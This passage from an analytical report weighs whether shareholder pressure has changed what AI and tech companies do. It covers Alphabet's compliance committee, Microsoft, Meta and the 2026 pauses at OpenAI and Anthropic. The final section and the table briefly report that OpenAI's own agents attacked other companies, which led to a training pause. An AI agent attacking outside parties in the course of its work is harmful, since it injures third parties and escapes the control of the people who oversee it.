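Anthropic does better on some of these points. Most of its directors are independent, and it has a separate chair, although she is the chief executive's sister. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq allows because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company". Neither company has set a date for its special voting rights to end.

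The larger difference is who could stop a reckless chief executive. At SpaceX, Musk is the only person who could realistically remove himself as chief executive. At Anthropic, the trust could remove the chief executive through its directors, and four founders could take away his board seat. Public shareholders cannot force such action at either company, but at Anthropic they could try to persuade several people, some of whom have no money at stake.

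OpenAI is the one developer that put off a listing. Altman cited safety concerns in September 2026 when he ruled out going public that year, and Levine asked roughly the same of Anthropic a month later. There is no sign that shareholders had asked OpenAI to wait, and its plans may not have changed much. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025) had already cited people familiar with the company's discussions as saying that a listing could come as soon as 2027, which is when investors now expect it. But OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, so it had at least prepared for an earlier date. By October it also had other reasons to wait, as eight states sued it that month for allegedly hiding risks and neglecting safeguards.

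When OpenAI lists, its new shareholders will probably be in much the same position as Anthropic's. The OpenAI Foundation keeps control over the choice of directors, so public investors who want more caution would have to persuade the Foundation's board.

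## Has shareholder pressure changed what AI companies do?

Anthropic announced new access for outside evaluators within about a day of New York City's letter about its listing, but it had promised embedded evaluators a month earlier. Many claims of shareholder influence rely on similar coincidences in timing. Testing them requires determining how much the company changed and whether it would have changed anyway.

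### How to test a claim of influence

An investor might get any of these from an AI company, listed from the least substantial to the most:

1. a meeting with managers or directors
2. a disclosure, such as a report or a published policy
3. a board committee or another new internal process
4. a limit on a product or a customer
5. a change in how the company trains or releases its models

A company can hold meetings and publish reports for years without changing a product. Changes to training or release rank higher because they can reduce the danger directly, and they may cost the company billions of dollars. The ranking is rough, since a report that exposes a serious flaw does more good than a committee that never challenges the company's decisions.

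Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a company agreed to a change in March and investors first asked for it the following November, their request didn't cause the change. A request that came first may not have caused it either, because investors often file proposals on subjects already in the news, and companies respond to the news too.

A company's own explanation for a change is useful evidence, but companies and investors both have reasons to slant their accounts. A company that credits campaigners invites more campaigns, so it will usually present the change as its own idea. Investors like to report successes to their clients and members. A statement is therefore better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a company credits campaigners.

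The hardest part of judging investors' influence is accounting for everyone else who was pressing the company. Staff, journalists or regulators might have produced the same change on their own, even if investors took part throughout.

This test will miss some real influence. An executive might drop a plan because she expects a hostile vote, and nobody outside the company would know. A low grade therefore means that the public evidence is weak, though investors may still have influenced the company.

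### Where Alphabet's new committee came from

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that SHARE's proposal on AI oversight prompted this, and calls it the only shareholder proposal that year that could be said to have influenced the company.

SHARE's proposal could not have led Alphabet's board to create the new committee, because SHARE must have finished writing the proposal after the committee was created. In the text, which appears in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, SHARE objects to changes that Alphabet made to its committees in October 2025.

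Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for employees of Bucks County, brought a derivative suit accusing Alphabet's leaders of failing in their duties by letting Google break competition law. The *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the board to create a Risk and Compliance Committee and turn the existing Audit and Compliance Committee into an audit committee.

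| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | The pension funds sue |
| 15 December 2022 | The two sides meet for their first full day of mediation |
| 13 March 2025 | They agree on the terms, including the new committee |
| 30 September 2025 | The judge gives final approval |
| 22 October 2025 | The judge enters judgment, and Alphabet adopts the committee's charter |
| After 22 October 2025 | SHARE completes its proposal, which mentions the charter changes and the settlement |
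| 5 June 2026 | Shareholders reject the proposal |

The judgment date comes from Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), and the charter date comes from Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*.

Alphabet has given two accounts of the committee's origin. In July 2025 its lawyer, Boris Feldman, told Judge Rita Lin that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit", according to the *Transcript of Proceedings* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He said the two sides had fought harder over the committee than over money, and he didn't believe the company would have agreed to it without the lawsuit. But the chair's letter in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) presents the committee as reflecting the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and doesn't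 mention the lawsuit.

Feldman and the chair both had an interest in how they described events. Feldman wanted Lin to approve the settlement, so he had reason to stress what the suit had achieved, and the chair was writing to shareholders about to vote on the directors. The written terms support Feldman. SHARE doesn't claim credit either, and its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) traces the committee to the settlement.

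### How much the lawsuit changed

Lin saw value in the committee but doubted that the suit had caused much else. Alphabet had begun other compliance reforms in about 2021 and 2022, and she thought they were more likely a response to regulators' investigations. Feldman admitted that he didn't know whether Alphabet would have made them without the suit, though he said the company had designed them with a settlement in mind. He also warned that if judges gave no credit for early reforms, plaintiffs' lawyers would tell companies to delay them until a settlement was ready.

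The settlement also commits Alphabet to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years. Lin noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that this was total spending, not an addition to the existing budget. Feldman told her that the most comparable programme had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, Alphabet would reach $500 million in under six and a half years.

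Lin compared the promise to guaranteeing her teenage son a $15 allowance when he already received $20. Feldman replied that the programme's cost was only part of what Alphabet spent on compliance, and that he expected the company to spend the $500 million well before the ten-year limit. But if Alphabet was already spending more than his figures showed, the promise added even less. Lin approved the settlement in September but awarded the funds' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

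In *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), lawyers described the case as a reminder that derivative suits can force internal reform. The case also shows how much such suits can depend on government investigations. During the settlement talks, Alphabet gave the pension funds 133,000 documents that Google had already handed to the Texas attorney general, and later more than 50,000 pages of exhibits from antitrust trials. Shareholders who wanted to sue over the safety of an AI model would have much less evidence unless a regulator had investigated first.

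The suit was also slow, taking almost three years and eleven months from filing to the committee's charter. On that schedule, a suit filed the day OpenAI released ChatGPT would have produced a committee in October 2026.

### What the committee can do about AI

The committee has three members and must meet at least four times a year. It can investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records and employees, and can hire its own advisers. Those powers would help directors who were worried about an AI model. The charter covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks but mentions neither AI nor human rights.

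AI may fall largely outside the committee's remit because one clause excludes risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly. When Alphabet opposed SHARE's proposal, it said the full board directs AI oversight, with support from its committees. The company could therefore point to the new committee when shareholders ask about AI risk, while the committee could regard AI as mainly the board's job.

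The same reorganisation removed a reference to civil and human rights that other investors valued, which Alphabet had added to its audit committee's written duties in 2020. The settlement required the board to take some regulatory and compliance duties out of that committee's charter, but it did not mention human rights. The board could have moved the human rights wording to the new committee's charter, but did not. SHARE complained that no committee was now clearly responsible for civil and human rights risks.

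Alphabet replied that broad wording keeps its committees "nimble and flexible" as risks change. That is a reasonable argument for not listing every possible danger in a charter, but a less convincing one for deleting a duty that had been there for five years, since the old wording didn't stop the committee from considering anything else.

SHARE's proposal had a small effect. In its reply, Alphabet explained for the first time since the reorganisation that the full board shared AI oversight with three committees (audit, risk and compliance, and compensation). SHARE acknowledged this but argued that a comment in response to a proposal could not replace a written duty. Disclosure is near the bottom of the ranking, but this one is easy to attribute to the proposal because Alphabet wrote it in reply.

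### Disclosure in exchange for a withdrawal

The AFL-CIO, the trade-union federation whose proposal did well at Apple, also filed AI proposals at Disney and Comcast for their 2024 meetings. It said it withdrew them after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI (Hudson 2024, *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks*).

The timing is consistent with shareholder influence. In January, SEC staff had rejected Disney's request to leave the proposal off its ballot as a matter of ordinary business, so the company faced a vote unless it reached a deal. The exchange is also evidence of influence, because the federation gave up something the companies wanted it to. This makes the case easier to attribute to shareholder pressure than a policy that appears a few months after a vote.

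Investors weren't the only source of pressure, though. Actors and writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and Disney and Comcast might have published something in 2024 just to reassure them. The AFL-CIO also represents workers, so its role as a shareholder is hard to separate from its role in the labour movement.

The federation's similar campaigns at Amazon and Netflix were still heading for a vote that April. Netflix had faced the same strikes as Disney, so neither the strikes nor the threat of a vote guaranteed an early deal.

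Disney and Comcast mostly use AI rather than build the most powerful models. More disclosure from them might help an actor find out whether a studio plans to copy her voice, but it wouldn't make a frontier model safer. A campaigner clearly got Microsoft to promise to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, but that promise doesn't change the company's AI either.

The investor coalition on ethical AI has a claim to credit for a larger number of disclosures, but the evidence is weaker. The claim relies on what some companies told coalition members privately, and ChatGPT's success may explain many of the other disclosures.

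### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft made a more substantial change in September 2025, when it gave up some business by cutting off certain services to an Israeli military unit because of how the unit was using its technology. Shareholders had filed their proposal on human rights due diligence about three months earlier, so they could have influenced the decision.

The investors who filed the proposal give journalists more of the credit. Investor Advocates for Social Justice say that Microsoft carried out its second review only after the media had reported the misuse by Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Microsoft's first review had found no evidence of misuse, so the news reports are the most obvious reason for the different result. The investors' account is more believable because it would have suited them to say that their proposal had forced the second review.

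Employees had been raising the same risks since 2024, before either group did, and some of them protested publicly. The filers cite a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help in tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". If that report is right, managers took the protests seriously, though mainly as a problem to contain. Microsoft fired four of the protesters within weeks of the news about surveillance data.

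Investors may still have made some difference. By July, Microsoft knew that it would probably face a vote in December, and that a proposal about failed checks would attract more support if the company ignored the news reports. But Microsoft was accused of storing mass surveillance data, and the great pressure this created from the press and staff might well have led to the restriction even with no proposal on the ballot.

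The shareholders' influence is easier to see in Microsoft's next steps. They had asked for a report on whether its checks work, and in November, shortly before the vote, the company told them about stronger due diligence and a new portal for raising concerns. Companies add material to their proxy statements to influence votes, so the proposal probably affected at least the timing of that announcement. But the portal could equally be a response to staff protests, since employees had complained that nobody listened to them.

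Neither step ended the relationship with the Israeli military. The filers made the same request again in 2026, which suggests they don't think they have won.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Companies can also undo commitments, and shareholders have had little success preventing this. In 2018, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, such as weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that promise in 2025.

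Shareholders had no vote on the removal because the principles were a company policy, which managers could change without asking anyone outside the company. The most an investor could normally do was file a proposal for the next annual meeting. SHARE wrote in its 2026 notice that the change left shareholders wondering whether the board had known about it.

Alphabet told shareholders in its proxy statement for the 2026 meeting that the principles "continue to guide" its work. That may be true of the current version, but a shareholder who read only this passage wouldn't learn that the principles no longer include the promise on weapons.

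The removal also exposes a weakness in how investors measure progress. The ethical AI coalition first asked companies to publish principles, and counts how many have done so. Google would have passed that test both before and after it dropped the pledge. Investors could measure progress better by comparing the text from year to year and recording what each company had taken out.

No large group of shareholders is known to have fought for the pledge before Google removed it, so it would be unfair to call this a failed campaign. Some shareholders may have welcomed the change, since it allowed the company to compete for military contracts. The case shows only that investors' general support for responsible AI was not enough to protect a specific promise.

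### Meta and children's safety

Meta's shareholders asked for changes on children's safety at annual meetings for years, but Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them each time. When the company agreed to major changes in August 2026, it did so to settle a lawsuit brought by state governments.

The states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hid what it knew about the risks. According to the California Attorney General, the trial began on 18 August 2026 and the coalition included 51 attorneys general. Meta settled eight days later. It denies the allegations, and the settlement needs a judge's approval.

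Reports differ on the size of Meta's settlement with the states. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts it at up to $17 billion over ten years, and Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, puts it at $17.1 billion. Meta put the total at about $18 billion, according to Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci (2026), in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction*. Of that total, $12.7 billion would go to the states, and the other $5.3 billion depends on whether TikTok and YouTube take similar steps and make their own payments.

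The product changes go well beyond anything AI proposals have asked for. NPR reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must stop showing them how many likes other minors' posts receive, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. It must also hire an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to talk to the attorneys general.

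Shareholders at other companies have asked for outside assessments and lost. The states got an auditor because Meta faced a trial and a court could enforce any agreement. An advisory vote gives a company with a controlling founder no comparable reason to agree.

The settlement also addresses the risk that a company that holds back alone will lose out to its rivals. Some terms tighten if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar ones. For example, the daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and Meta would pay more. Meta therefore loses less if its rivals refuse to follow. A universal owner would struggle to arrange the same thing because TikTok isn't publicly listed.

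The defeated proposals gave Meta's directors warnings about children, which made it harder for the company to claim it had not been told. They may also have kept the subject in the news. But the states had their own investigators and evidence, and neither Meta nor California credited shareholders in its statement, so the states would very probably have sued without the proposals.

The result at Meta is a fair guide to what an advisory vote can do at several of the companies that build the most powerful models. A defender of shareholder voting could call Meta a bad test because one man controls it, but founders also control Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX.

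### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Changes to training and release matter most for catastrophic risk. AI companies made several in 2026, including OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview.

There is no public sign that an investor caused either decision. OpenAI paused after its own agents attacked other companies, which would have alarmed managers whoever owned the shares. Anthropic made its decision because the model was skilled at finding ways into computer systems. Both companies were private at the time, so their owners couldn't use Rule 14a-8, and the best-known letters from public investors came later. Levine's letter to Anthropic used Amodei's own argument, so in that case the developer seems to have influenced the investor.

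Jaan Tallinn has a better claim to have been early, since Anthropic declined to sign his institute's call for a pause about three and a half years before Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Tallinn may have helped make the idea of a slowdown respectable, but by then the models had also become far more capable and started causing real incidents. It would take private letters or minutes to show that an old conversation with an investor mattered more than those events.

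Many early backers had a reason to oppose a pause because they were waiting to sell their shares. But shareholders' interests may have favoured caution even without any pressure, because managers who own stock also lose money when an accident hurts the company. Such caution would support the argument that carelessness costs the company money, but it wouldn't be evidence that engagement works.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also have privately asked the developers they fund for restraint, though they compete with those developers too. The best evidence of investor influence on training would be a letter in which one of them asked for a pause before it happened, but nobody has published one.

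### The cases compared

The table grades each case by the most substantial change and by the public evidence that investors caused it. "Strong" means a binding agreement or a direct reply links the change to investors. "Moderate" means the timing fits and there is some other sign of investor influence. "Weak" means pressure from others explains the change at least as well.

| Case | What changed | Evidence that investors caused it | Other causes |
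|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, 2025 | Board committee | Strong for the antitrust suit; none for the AI proposal | Competition regulators |
| Alphabet's account of who oversees AI, 2026 | Disclosure | Strong | None obvious |
| AFL-CIO deals with Disney and Comcast, 2024 | Promise of disclosure | Moderate to strong | Strikes by actors and writers |
| First AI principles at companies the coalition approached | Disclosure | Moderate at some companies | ChatGPT's success |
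| Microsoft's portal and stronger due diligence, 2025 | Internal process | Moderate | Staff protests and news reports |
| Microsoft's limits on an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Limit on a customer | Weak | News reports, staff and rights groups |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2025 | Company withdrew it | No sign that investors could prevent it | Possible military contracts |
| Meta's changes for users under 18, 2026 | Limits on products and an outside auditor | Weak | Lawsuit by state governments |
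| OpenAI's pause in training, 2026 | Change in training | None public | Its agents' attack on other companies |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, 2026 | Change in release | None public | The model's hacking ability |
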